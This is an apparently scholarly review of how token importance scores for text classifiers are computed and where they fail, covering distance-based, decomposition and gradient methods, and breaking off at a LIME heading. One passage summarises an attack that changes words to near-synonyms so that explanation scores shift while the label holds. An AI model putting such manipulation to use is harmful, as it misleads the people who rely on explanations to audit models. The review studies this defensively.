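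Babiker and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with cosine on IMDB by deleting the highest-scored tokens until the predicted label changed. This took 9% of the tokens with Euclidean distance and 15% with cosine, or four to five tokens versus seven to eight in a 50-token review. That is a substantial improvement, although the thesis describes Euclidean distance as only a little better. Neither publication identifies the network or reports how much the figures vary between runs.

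Babiker suggests that Euclidean distance does better because the magnitude of a vector is essential for attribution, even though the training term uses only the angle. Magnitude could well matter, since a token with a long embedding has more influence on the text's average. But among tokens pointing in the same direction as the class vector, Euclidean distance gives the best score to those closest to it in length, so a longer embedding can lower the score. If the class vectors had grown much longer than the embeddings, Euclidean distance would rank tokens nearly the same way as the dot product, and the result would be evidence for the dot product over cosine. Scoring the same network by dot product would test this, but the comparison covers only Euclidean distance and cosine.

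Babiker writes the output layer's decision as a comparison of products of three terms, the weight vector's length, the hidden vector's length and the cosine between them. The SFFA token score goes back to cosine and leaves out both lengths. It also uses the position-dependent vector $x_i'$ instead of the plain embedding, so the same word can score differently in different places. For example, if one number in a word's embedding is 0.5, it becomes $(0.9 + 0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.7$ where the matching number in the position code is 0.9, and −0.2 where that number is −0.9. Moving a word can therefore change the sign of parts of its vector, even if the sentence's meaning stays the same.

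### What standardising removes

Standardising doesn't change the order of the tokens within a text, so it has no effect on tests that delete the top-ranked tokens. But it makes the scores in every text add up to zero, so unless all the distances are equal, some token always has a positive score and looks important. A token with a negative score is further from the class vector than the text's average, but it isn't necessarily evidence against the class. For example, a mildly positive word in a glowing review could easily score below zero.

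Standardising also removes the difference between a text with strong evidence and a text with none. One text might have distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and another 1.90, 1.91 and 1.92. In the first, one token is much closer to the class vector than the others, while all three tokens in the second are about as far away as "the" was in the earlier example. Both texts get scores of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a user who highlights every token scoring above 1 will highlight one token in each.

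The highest possible score for a text of $T$ tokens is $\sqrt{T-1}$, which is 1.41 for three tokens and 7 for fifty. The +1.41 for "great" is therefore almost the maximum for a three-token text, but it would be unremarkable in a full review. This makes averaging a word's scores over many texts a risky way to measure its general importance.

Other ways of turning distances into scores avoid these problems. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) compares parts of an input with learned prototypes, vectors that play a similar role to class vectors, and scores a distance $d$ as

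$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a close match and approaches zero as the distance grows, and the rest of the input has no effect on it. With a very small $\varepsilon$, the text with one close token would get 1.61, 0.37 and 0.15, and all three tokens of the other text would get about 0.24. This also deals with Babiker's objection to the inverse distance, because the score can't exceed $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It would still rank "superb" below "the", since it depends only on the Euclidean distance.

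### A token's exact share in the nearest-vector classifier

For a network with several layers between the embeddings and the label, no simple formula gives a token's true share of the decision. The small classifier in DISK-CSV is an exception, because the cosine it relies on, between the average embedding $\bar x$ and a class vector, splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\cos(\bar x, v) = \frac{\bar x \cdot v}{\|\bar x\|\,\|v\|} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{x_i \cdot v}{T\,\|\bar x\|\,\|v\|}.$$

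The denominator is the same for every token in the text, so a token's share is proportional to its dot product with the class vector. Babiker and colleagues instead score tokens by cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of the token's embedding.

In the three-token example, the exact shares are 0.71 for "superb", 0.27 for "great" and 0.02 for "the", which add up to the text's cosine of 1.00. The cosine scores for the same tokens are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.71. The token "the" contributes less than 2% of the total because its embedding is short, and a short embedding barely affects an average, whatever its direction. Its cosine score, however, makes it look almost three quarters as important as "great".

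Dot products also show what it would take to change the label. The classifier prefers class $p$ to class $q$ if

$$\sum_i x_i \cdot (u_p - u_q) > 0,$$

where $u_p$ and $u_q$ are the two class vectors scaled to length one. The length of $\bar x$ has dropped out because it is the same for both classes. Deleting a token removes its term from the sum, so the preference reverses only if that term is larger than the whole sum.

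This matters for what Babiker and colleagues call a semi-counterfactual explanation, which scores words against a class that the classifier did not predict. The user is supposed to infer from the scores that the prediction would have been different without a certain word. But suppose the negative class vector in the example is $(-2, 0)$. "Superb" has a cosine of −1 with it, the lowest possible value, yet deleting "superb" leaves the text positive because "great" is enough to keep it so. The user therefore can't tell from a single word's cosine whether the label depends on that word.

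The mismatch arises because the classifier averages first and takes the cosine afterwards. The classifier in *Learning to Explain* (2025) instead takes the cosine of each sentence's vector with a set of prototypes, computes the sentence's logits from those cosines, and then adds up the logits of all the sentences. Each sentence's contribution to a final logit is therefore exactly the logit computed for that sentence. DISK-CSV could get a similar match by scaling every embedding to length one before averaging, but this would change the classifier. Using dot products as scores would leave the classifier unchanged.

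### Phrases, hypotheses and concepts

LDAV, DISK-CSV and SFFA all score a phrase by averaging its words' vectors and treating the average as a single token. With fixed embeddings, this only averages the words' dot products and then divides by the length of the averaged vector, because the dot product of an average is the average of the dot products. Babiker and colleagues argue in the DISK-CSV paper that phrase scores give users something new, because merging the separate scores of "not", "too" and "bad" would not produce the importance of "not too bad". For cosines, this is true only in the narrow sense that the phrase score also depends on the word vectors' lengths and the angles between them.

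That division can make a phrase score higher than any of its words. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ each have a cosine of 0.71 with the class vector $(2, 0)$, while their average, $(1, 0)$, has a cosine of 1. This may be why "bad cough" scores higher for "go to hospital" than "cough" alone (0.993 against 0.984). However, the division can't change the sign, so if every word in a phrase has a positive cosine with a class vector, the phrase must too.

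SFFA uses phrase scores to break a text down into a hierarchy. Babiker's algorithm tries every possible cut of the text, averages the vectors on each side, and takes the absolute difference between the two averages' cosines with the class vector. It cuts where this difference is smallest, then repeats the process on each piece until only single tokens remain. Babiker calls the difference an interaction score, but it only measures how much the two sides' scores differ. Two words that both score 0.5 have an interaction of zero, however much their meanings depend on each other. The rule tends to keep a word of praise attached to a negative word beside it, which may explain why "not really funny" stays together in one of his examples.

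Phrase scores also let users query a model without giving it a text. The motivating example in the LDAV paper is a doctor who wants to know whether a classifier for kidney disease associates the disease with low blood pressure, alone or together with heart disease. Babiker and colleagues demonstrate this with four phrases and the class vectors of a network trained on AG News.

| Phrase | World | Sports | Business | Science and technology | Sum |
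|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corona virus | 0.66 | −1.14 | 1.72 | −0.79 | 0.45 |
| corona virus infection | −0.65 | −0.73 | 0.35 | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| sentiment classification | −0.58 | −1.22 | 0.36 | 1.42 | −0.02 |
| sentiment analysis | −0.30 | −1.49 | 1.06 | −0.79 | −1.52 |

They conclude that the network associates "sentiment analysis" with business but "sentiment classification" with science and technology. They also conclude that adding the word "infection" moved "corona virus" from business to science.

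It is unclear how these scores were standardised. A phrase has only one distance to each class vector, so there are no other tokens to standardise over. If the scores were standardised over the four classes, each row would add up to zero, but only the "sentiment classification" row does, allowing for rounding. Misprints could explain two of the others. The "corona virus" row adds up to zero if 1.72 should be 1.27, and the "sentiment analysis" row does if the last number should be 0.73. With these corrections, the squares of the scores in each row also add up to about four, as they should for four standardised scores. If the second correction is right, "sentiment analysis" is fairly close to science and technology as well, and the contrast with "sentiment classification" is weaker than it seems.

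Standardising over classes would also give every phrase a positive score for some class, so no phrase could be scored as unrelated to all of them. With two classes, as in the kidney example, every phrase would score +1 for one class and −1 for the other, whether it was "low blood pressure" or "and the".

The lengths of the class vectors also matter here. When one phrase is compared with several classes, the squared length of its vector is the same for every class, so the ranking depends only on $2\,v_c \cdot x - \|v_c\|^2$. A class with an unusually long vector is therefore far from most phrases. Sports has the lowest score in all four rows, probably because none of the phrases is about sport, but a long sports vector would have the same effect.

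The concept test in the same paper has the two-value problem. Babiker and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a published list of positive opinion words, did the same for a list of negative ones, and scored both averages against the two IMDB class vectors. The positive class vector scored +1 with the positive list and −1 with the negative list, and the negative class vector scored the reverse. They conclude that the vectors capture positive and negative sentiment.

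Any two unequal distances $a < b$ have the mean $(a+b)/2$ and the standard deviation $(b-a)/2$, so their scores are always +1 and −1. The test therefore shows only which list is closer to each class vector, and distances of 1.000 and 1.001 would give the same result. If the two class vectors are nearly opposite and the two averages are similar in length, the two comparisons are nearly equivalent, and both would come out right by chance about half the time. The result is in the expected direction, but the raw distances would have been much more informative.

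### "Not good" and "not sucks"

The DISK-CSV paper includes a table of word and phrase scores to show that the method can handle phrases. Four of the table's entries concern negation.

| Word or phrase | Cosine with the positive vector |
|---|---|
| good | 0.756 |
| not good | −0.151 |
| sucks | −0.607 |
| not sucks | 0.688 |

"Not" seems to reverse whatever follows it, as it does in English. But averaging fixed embeddings can't produce this pattern. Write $n$, $g$ and $s$ for the embeddings of "not", "good" and "sucks", and $v$ for the positive class vector. A cosine has the same sign as the dot product, so the entries for "good" and "not good" require

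$$g\cdot v > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (n+g)\cdot v < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad n\cdot v < 0.$$

The entries for "sucks" and "not sucks" require

$$s\cdot v < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (n+s)\cdot v > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad n\cdot v > 0.$$

"Not" would have to point both away from the positive vector and towards it. This is impossible whatever the vectors' lengths or number of dimensions, so one set of embeddings can't produce all four entries under the stated rule. To reverse the next word's meaning, the effect of "not" would have to depend on that word, but a fixed vector can only push every phrase in the same direction.

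The "cold+fever" entry in the health-line data also breaks the rule. "Cold" has a cosine of 0.168 with the "home care" vector and "fever" has 0.933, so the two together must have a positive cosine, but the table gives −0.532. The table also gives "cold+fever" a cosine of 0.961 with "go to hospital". These two values would put the class vectors at most 138 degrees apart, whereas the scores for "cough+sore throat", −0.995 and 0.995, put them at least 168 degrees apart. At least one number in the "cold+fever" row must therefore be a misprint or come from a different model.

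The negation entries are harder to explain as a misprint, because they look sensible. Babiker and colleagues may have taken the phrase vectors from a later layer, where "not" can affect the vector of the word after it, or given some two-word phrases their own vocabulary entries. The rows may also come from different trained networks. If any of these is true, the table doesn't show that averaging static embeddings can handle negation.

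Babiker reprints the table in his thesis with the same numbers and repeats in the caption that phrase scores come from averaging the embeddings. He again cites "good" and "not good" as an example of how the method can score phrases, but doesn't explain how "not" could work in both directions. He doesn't return to these scores in the next chapter, where SFFA's position-dependent vectors replace the plain average.

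## Reading token scores from the representations of an unmodified classifier

LDAV and SFFA rely on training to bring the token embeddings and the class vectors together. Several recent methods instead leave a trained classifier unchanged and compute token scores from its contextual representations, sometimes also using its output layer.

### The classification head applied to every token

BERT passes the final vector of its CLS token to a classification head, the layer or layers that compute the logits. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) apply the same head to the final vectors of the other tokens. Each token's score is the resulting logit for the class the model predicts for the whole text. They call this method Logit Attribution (LogAt).

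If the head is a single linear layer and $h_i$ is the final contextual representation of token $i$, the score is

$$w_c \cdot h_i + b_c.$$

The constant $b_c$ is the same for every token, so LogAt ranks tokens by their dot product with the class vector $w_c$.

BERT's usual head isn't linear. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write it out as two layers with a non-linear function between them, which in BERT is tanh. With $W$ and $a$ as the weights and constants of the first layer, the LogAt score becomes

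$$w_c \cdot \tanh(W h_i + a) + b_c.$$

The score is still a dot product with a class vector, but the first layer transforms the token's vector beforehand, so no single direction in the space of $h_i$ represents the class. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, doubling a token's vector doesn't double its score, and two tokens with very different vectors can score almost the same. Training also fitted the head only to CLS vectors, so its output for other tokens may be meaningless.

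Explaining one logit on its own can also give different explanations for two classifiers that always output the same probabilities. Suppose we add the same vector $u$ to the weight vector of every class in a linear head. All the logits for a text change by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the LogAt score of token $i$ changes by $u \cdot h_i$, which differs between tokens and can reorder them. Subtracting another class's logit, as in Babiker's contrastive score, would solve this.

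Abbasi and colleagues also apply LogAt to Llama 2, a language model in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The head reads the last token's vector. A token's LogAt score is therefore the logit that the classifier would produce if the text ended at that token. In "entirely predictable and lacks energy", the word "and" gets the score of "entirely predictable and", which is probably high for the negative class although "and" adds nothing. The last token always gets the classifier's own logit, even if it is a full stop. The difference between neighbouring scores would better measure what each token adds.

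### Multiplying by the length of the embedding

NormXLogit, the full method, multiplies the LogAt score by $\|x_i\|$, the length of the token's static embedding. Abbasi and colleagues include this factor because earlier research found that rarer, more informative words have longer embeddings, and because attention adds up token vectors, so longer vectors should contribute more to the result.

The second reason doesn't work for Llama 2. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how models of this kind divide each token's vector by its size before attention mixes the tokens. The first attention layer therefore receives no information about the embedding's length, though the length can still matter because the model adds the layer's output to the unscaled vector. The first reason concerns how common a word is, not how the classifier uses it, so a rare surname may have a long embedding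 even if the classifier ignores it.

Multiplying by length also makes the ranking depend on the constant $b_c$. Suppose "lacks" has a logit of 2.0 and an embedding of length 1.0, while "predictable" has a logit of 1.5 and a length of 1.5. The products are 2.0 and 2.25, so "predictable" comes first. Subtracting 1 from every class's constant leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but the products become 1.0 and 0.75, so "lacks" comes first.

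Some models predict a number instead of a class, such as how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. For these, Abbasi and colleagues define the LogAt score as the absolute distance between the head's output for the token and the model's own prediction:

$$\bigl|f(h_i) - f(h_{\text{CLS}})\bigr|.$$

With a linear head, this is $|w \cdot (h_i - h_{\text{CLS}})|$, the distance between the two vectors along the head's weight vector.

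The formula seems to rank tokens in the wrong order. The argument for LogAt is that the CLS vector ends up similar to the most important tokens, so their distances should be small. But if the model predicts 4.0, a token with an output of 3.9 scores 0.1, while one with an output of 1.0 scores 3.0. Reversing the ranking would fix this for LogAt but not for NormXLogit, because multiplying by length would then rank the supposedly informative words lower.

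### PLEX: learning to imitate LIME and SHAP

Other methods compare each word with the CLS vector instead of a class vector. The CLS vector summarises the text for the classifier, so one might expect the words that mattered most to lie close to it. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) tested this by measuring Euclidean distances in all 12 layers of a BERT emotion classifier. *PFLex*, a related workshop paper by the same researchers, compared the distances with LIME scores for 100 sentences. In the first layer, the words that LIME scored highly tended to be further from the CLS vector than other words, but in the last layer they were much closer. The researchers concluded that distance was related to importance but was not enough to explain a prediction.

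*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) suggests that a word's closeness to CLS might not show which class the word supports. In the paper's simple attention model, a word's dot product with the CLS embedding reflected how unevenly the word was distributed between positive and negative texts, but only its dot product with the output vector showed which of the two it appeared in more often.

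To get from distances to usable scores, Rahulamathavan and colleagues trained a small twin network, which passes the CLS vector and the word's final vector through the same two layers. The word's score is the cosine of the two outputs. Training compares this cosine, $s_w$, with the word's LIME or SHAP score, $I_w$, using the loss

$$\alpha\,|I_w|\,|s_w - I_w|,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant.

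The training data came from four classifiers that detect fake news, fake COVID-19 news, emotions in tweets and signs of depression in Reddit posts. Each task used 400 sentences per class, which gave 25,000 to 50,000 pairs of a word and a CLS vector. For each task, the researchers trained one network on LIME scores and another on SHAP scores. Computing the scores took about one hour with LIME or three with SHAP, and training took another six hours. PLEX therefore avoids perturbation only after training, and each new classifier requires a separate network.

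The factor $|I_w|$ makes the network concentrate on words with large LIME scores, but it also means that the loss barely penalizes large outputs for words with scores near zero. If a word's LIME score is 0.01 and the network gives it 0.91, the loss is 0.009 (leaving out $\alpha$). Giving 0.6 to a word that should have 0.5 produces a loss of 0.05, over five times as much. If a word's LIME score is exactly zero, the loss is zero whatever the network outputs. This may partly explain why PLEX and SHAP agreed on the sign of 98% of words with scores of at least 0.05 in magnitude, but only just over 75% of all words.

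The loss in the workshop paper doesn't have this flaw. It is $-I_w s_w + \lambda s_w^2$, summed over a group of words, with $\lambda = 1$. The researchers present it as a form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but completing the square gives

$$\left(s_w - \tfrac{1}{2}I_w\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}I_w^2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so this is ordinary least squares with half the LIME score as the target. It pulls words with a LIME score of zero towards zero.

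With either loss, the network learns to predict another method's explanations. Its input comes from the classifier's vectors, but it is never given the classifier's output when a word is missing. If LIME systematically overrates some kind of word, PLEX will learn to do so too, and Rahulamathavan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. PLEX could still improve on LIME, whose scores vary randomly from run to run, because a network trained on thousands of those scores may average out some of the noise. That could explain why removing PLEX's top words sometimes reduced accuracy more than removing LIME's. Rahulamathavan and colleagues also count some disagreements, such as over "brew fresh coffee", as cases where PLEX captures the context better, but this is a judgement of plausibility.

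### SIDU: masks built from similarity to CLS

SIDU (Similarity Difference and Uniqueness) is a method for explaining image classifiers, which Parola, Jahromi and colleagues, in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, adapted to text. Their more successful version has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between each token's final vector and the CLS vector.
2. Build a series of masks. The first keeps only the token with the highest cosine, and each later mask lowers the threshold and keeps more, until the last one keeps the whole text.
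3. Run the classifier with each mask, either setting the embeddings of the hidden tokens to zero or blocking attention to them.
4. Give each mask a weight, and score each token by adding up the weights of the best masks that keep it, divided by the number of masks used.

If $P$ is the classifier's output for the full text and $P_m$ its output with mask $m$, the weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|P-P_m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cdot\sum_{n}\|P_m-P_n\|.$$

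The first factor favours masks that preserve the prediction ($\sigma$ sets how strictly), and the second favours masks whose output differs from that of the other masks.

This method ranks tokens by geometry alone, although it also uses perturbation. Each mask contains all the tokens of the one before it, so a token with a higher cosine is in every mask that contains a token with a lower cosine. Since the weights are never negative, the score of the token with the higher cosine can't be lower. For three masks with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the three tokens get totals of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and any other non-negative weights would leave them in the same order or tied. Running the classifier on the masked texts only changes the gaps between the scores. A deletion test of this method would therefore mostly test the cosine with CLS.

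The second version uses persistent homology, which finds groups that persist as a threshold changes. It converts the cosines to angles and connects tokens $i$ and $j$ if $\exp(-|\theta_i-\theta_j|)$ is above a threshold. The masks leave out isolated tokens and keep stable groups. Parola and colleagues found that the resulting scores were about as high for irrelevant passages as for passages human annotators had marked relevant.

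This could happen because the formula compares the tokens' angles with each other, not with zero. If one token is at 10 degrees from the CLS vector and three others are at 60, 61 and 62 degrees, the three distant tokens form a group and the close one is isolated. The method can therefore leave out the token most similar to CLS.

### Distances outside text classification

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes TokenShapley, which also uses distances, but to explain generated text. It measures the cosine distance from each generated token's final-layer vector to the vector of every token in the context, then computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour predictor based on those distances.

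In *VISTA*, Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) score the words of a prompt without using the model being explained. They add up the words' GloVe vectors, which are static embeddings from an unrelated model, and measure how the sum's angle and length change when they remove a word. A third factor compares the word's vector with the sum in each dimension. They call the method model-agnostic, but it gives the same scores for every model, so it can only describe the prompt.

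The worked example is also mathematically impossible. Five of the seven words in the sentence have published angle scores above 0.5, which means that removing any one of them would turn the sum by more than 90 degrees. Each of the five would therefore have to contribute more than 100% of the sum's length in the sum's direction. The scores of the other two words imply positive contributions as well, but the seven contributions must add up to 100%.

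### Why a token's final vector is not its contribution

LogAt, PLEX and SIDU all use the final vectors of ordinary tokens, but a BERT classifier's head uses only the final CLS vector. Replacing all the other final vectors with random numbers would not change the label. Tokens influence the CLS vector through attention in the layers below, and those layers produce each token's own final vector as a separate output.

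In an invented one-layer example, a classifier reads the words "great film". Before the layer, "great" has a dot product of 4 with the positive class vector and "film" has 0. Attention then copies the vector of "great" to both "film" and CLS, and copies nothing from "film". Both words now get a LogAt score of 4, although the positive logit came entirely from "great".

Abbasi and colleagues applied RoBERTa's word-prediction head to each token in sentences where one word determines the grammar of another, as "sister" determines "writes" in "The sister of doctors writes". The logit for "plural" identified the determining word best, even though "plural" was not the word to be predicted. They suggest that this worked because the sentences all tested agreement in number. The head's logits evidently reflect what the token's vector encodes, which doesn't show how much the token contributed to the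 prediction.

Classifiers that average all the final vectors, like that of Grunenwald and colleagues, are a partial exception. With a linear head, the average of the LogAt scores equals the classifier's logit. This divides the logit among positions in the text, but the vector at each position also contains information from other words.

### Following each token through the layers

Decomposition methods try to recover what each input token passed on. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the fact that, with the attention weights held fixed, the output of an attention block for token $i$ is a sum, $y_i = \sum_j T_{ij}$ plus a constant, where $T_{ij}$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies. Their method, ALTI, scores token $j$ by how close $T_{ij}$ is to the whole:

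$$c_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\bigr).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so the second term is the Manhattan distance. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few dimensions in transformer vectors have extreme values, which would dominate Euclidean distance because it squares each difference.

This distance score compares a sum with its own parts, so a part's closeness to the sum can equal its contribution. If two tokens contribute 3 and 1 in some dimension, for a total of 4, the formula without the maximum gives them scores of 3 and 1. The equivalence fails when a part is larger than the whole. If the tokens contribute 5 and −3, for a total of 2, they score −1 and −3, even though the 5 makes the total positive. Euclidean distance ranked "superb" behind "the" in the earlier example for the same reason.

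ALTI then multiplies the contributions from layer to layer and takes the scores for the final CLS vector. It leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, and the classification head. Because it leaves out the head, it gives one set of scores per text and can't distinguish evidence for one class from evidence for another.

DecompX, by Modarressi and colleagues, keeps each input token's contribution as a vector instead of reducing it to a number. It splits every token's representation into one vector per input token and passes these vectors separately through each layer, including the feed-forward networks, and then through the head. The resulting numbers add up to the logit of the class, a property called completeness that distance scores lack.

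To split the logit into token shares, DecompX has to treat the non-linear steps as linear. Suppose two tokens supply 3 and −2 to a non-linear function, which turns the total of 1 into 0.8. DecompX multiplies both parts by 0.8, giving 2.4 and −1.6, which sum to 0.8. But if the tokens supply 2 and −3 to a function that outputs zero for negative inputs, as BERT's roughly does, both parts become zero, even though the output would have been 2 without the second token. DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so a token's share leaves out its effect on those weights. The shares add up to the whole logit, but they don't predict exactly what happens when a token is removed.

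When Modarressi and colleagues left out the classification head and scored tokens by the length of their part of the CLS vector, masking the top-scoring tokens lowered the predicted class's probability much less than it did with the head included. Leaving out the feed-forward networks had a smaller effect.

Hong and colleagues directly compared a token's own vector with its contribution, using DePass, a similar decomposition for generative language models. They gave the models questions along with false information and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in the models' hidden vectors. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own vectors align with the untruthful direction. DePass masks the same number of tokens, but chooses those that contribute most to that direction. On a set of factual questions, the false information reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 58%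 to 10%. Masking by alignment raised it to 26%, and masking by contribution raised it to 43%. Masking by contribution did better in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions, where masking by alignment was ahead by about 8 and 4 percentage points.

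## How gradient and perturbation methods compute token scores

Gradient and perturbation scores, unlike distance scores, measure how the classifier's output changes when a token changes. Here $f$ is the logit of the predicted class, as a function of the static embeddings $x_1$ to $x_T$.

These methods can measure the effect of changing a token slightly or of removing it completely, and the two can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor whose final capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. They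 call scores for the effect of a small change local, and scores for the effect of a feature's presence global. Someone asking why a review got its label usually wants global scores.

### Saliency and gradient times input

The gradient of $f$ with respect to a token is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the token's embedding. Saliency adds up their absolute values:

$$\sum_j \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|.$$

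*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum, while *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) uses the length of the gradient vector. Both methods score every token with one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text. The scores are local, and because they are never negative, they can't distinguish words that support the class from words that count against it.

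Gradient times input takes the same amount of computation and restores the sign. It takes the dot product of the embedding and its gradient, $x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes this method as treating the network as linear. The method uses the slope at the actual text as if that slope stayed the same all the way to an embedding of zeros.

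Gradient times input can underestimate an input's effect when part of the network has levelled off. Suppose the output is the tanh of a single input number, which is 3. The output is 0.995, and it would fall to 0 if the input were 0. But the slope at 3 is only about 0.01, so gradient times input gives a score of about 0.03.

The score also depends on how a method combines the dimensions. Wu and Ong multiply each embedding by its gradient element by element and take the length of the resulting vector, which discards the sign again. The length can also be high for a token with no net effect. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the embedding is $(3, -3)$, the dot product is 0 but the length is 4.2.

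### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average. It moves all the embeddings in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the tanh example, a baseline of 0 gives the correct score of 0.995. A program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a fixed number of points. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

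The main weakness of integrated gradients is the baseline. The usual choice, an embedding of zeros, doesn't belong to any word, and the classifier wasn't trained on the shrunken embeddings along the path. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) points out that text has no clearly defined reference token, and smooths gradients over similar texts instead. Sarpong and Commey list other possible baselines, including the average input, a random training example and a paraphrase of the sentence. A token's score means something different under each baseline, because each defines the token's absence differently.

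Gradient scores can also change drastically after small edits. Ivankay and colleagues wrote a program that replaces a few words with near-synonyms, choosing the swaps that change the scores most while the predicted class stays the same. In one film review, it changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage". The correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores was only 0.18. The classifier may have relied on different words after the edit, so the low correlation doesn't prove that either set of scores is unfaithful. With static embeddings, however, the same swaps would not change the raw distance of any word that wasn't replaced.

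### ε-LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, until it reaches the embeddings. In the version called ε-LRP, each input gets a share in proportion to what it supplied. If input $i$ adds $a_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose total including its constant is $a_j$, the relevance of input $i$ is

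$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{a_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a_j)}\,R_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The constants in the network can absorb some of the relevance, so the token scores may not add up to the logit.

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP is the same as gradient times input, except that the backward pass replaces the slope of each activation function $g$ with the ratio of the function's output to its input, $g(a)/a$. ε-LRP therefore needs only one modified backward pass.

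For ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If every activation function in a network is a ReLU and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, ε-LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input. With tanh, the two methods give different scores. In the earlier example, the ratio is 0.332 and ε-LRP gives 0.995, as integrated gradients does.

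The equivalence doesn't extend to BERT, which uses a smoother activation function called GELU. At an input of −1, GELU's ratio of output to input is 0.16 but its slope is −0.08, so the two methods pass back scores of opposite sign. Wu and Ong's argument for ignoring activation functions in LRP requires that the function always increase with its input. They acknowledge that GELU doesn't and leave the consequences to future work.

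The sigmoid function, which LSTMs use, causes a worse problem because its output at 0 is 0.5, so the ratio of output to input grows without limit near 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with such functions. LSTMs and attention layers also multiply units together, which the proof doesn't cover. Researchers have adapted LRP to LSTMs with special rules for these multiplications, so an ε-LRP result for an LSTM depends on which rules were used.

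### Contrast-CAT: subtracting a text from another class

Instead of a baseline of zeros, Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, use real texts that the classifier almost certainly wouldn't assign to the class. Their method works on contextual representations in every layer of a transformer. If $A_i^\ell$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $R_i^\ell$ is the corresponding vector in the reference text, the score is

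$$\sum_\ell \beta_i^\ell\;\nabla_{A_i^\ell} f\cdot\bigl(A_i^\ell - R_i^\ell\bigr),$$

where $\beta_i^\ell$ is the token's average attention weight. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two texts have in common, such as features of film reviews in general. It resembles Babiker's contrastive score, except that the comparison vectors come from an actual text and the gradient determines which differences count.

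As written, the formula pairs tokens by position, so it compares the third word of a review with whatever word is third in the reference. Han and colleagues reduce this arbitrariness by storing 30 references per class, each with a score below 0.001 for that class. They compute a set of token scores with each reference, test each set by deleting one token at a time, and record the average fall in probability. They then average only the sets whose fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean. If the falls are roughly normally distributed, this keeps about five of the 30 sets.

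The gradients need only one backward pass, but the deletion tests take 1,500 runs of the classifier for a text of 50 tokens, because they remove each token in turn for all 30 sets. The deletion tests also complicate comparisons with other methods, because Han and colleagues evaluate Contrast-CAT by deletion after using a version of the same test to select its scores. An experiment comparing references within the method gives clearer evidence that the contrast itself helps. References from other classes worked best, followed by random references and then references from the same class.

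### Occlusion

Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method. It removes one token and records how far the output falls:

$$f(\text{whole text}) - f(\text{text without token } i).$$

A perturbation method that removes one token at a time runs the classifier once per token, plus once on the whole text. It can remove a token by deleting it, replacing it with a special token or setting its embedding to zero.

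Because occlusion removes tokens one at a time, it misses evidence that appears twice. If "superb" and "masterpiece" are each enough to push the output to its maximum, removing either one changes nothing, and both score zero. Ancona and colleagues found a similar effect with an image of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest changed it more. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty centre of the zero, where the pixels had little effect individually but a large effect together.

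### LIME

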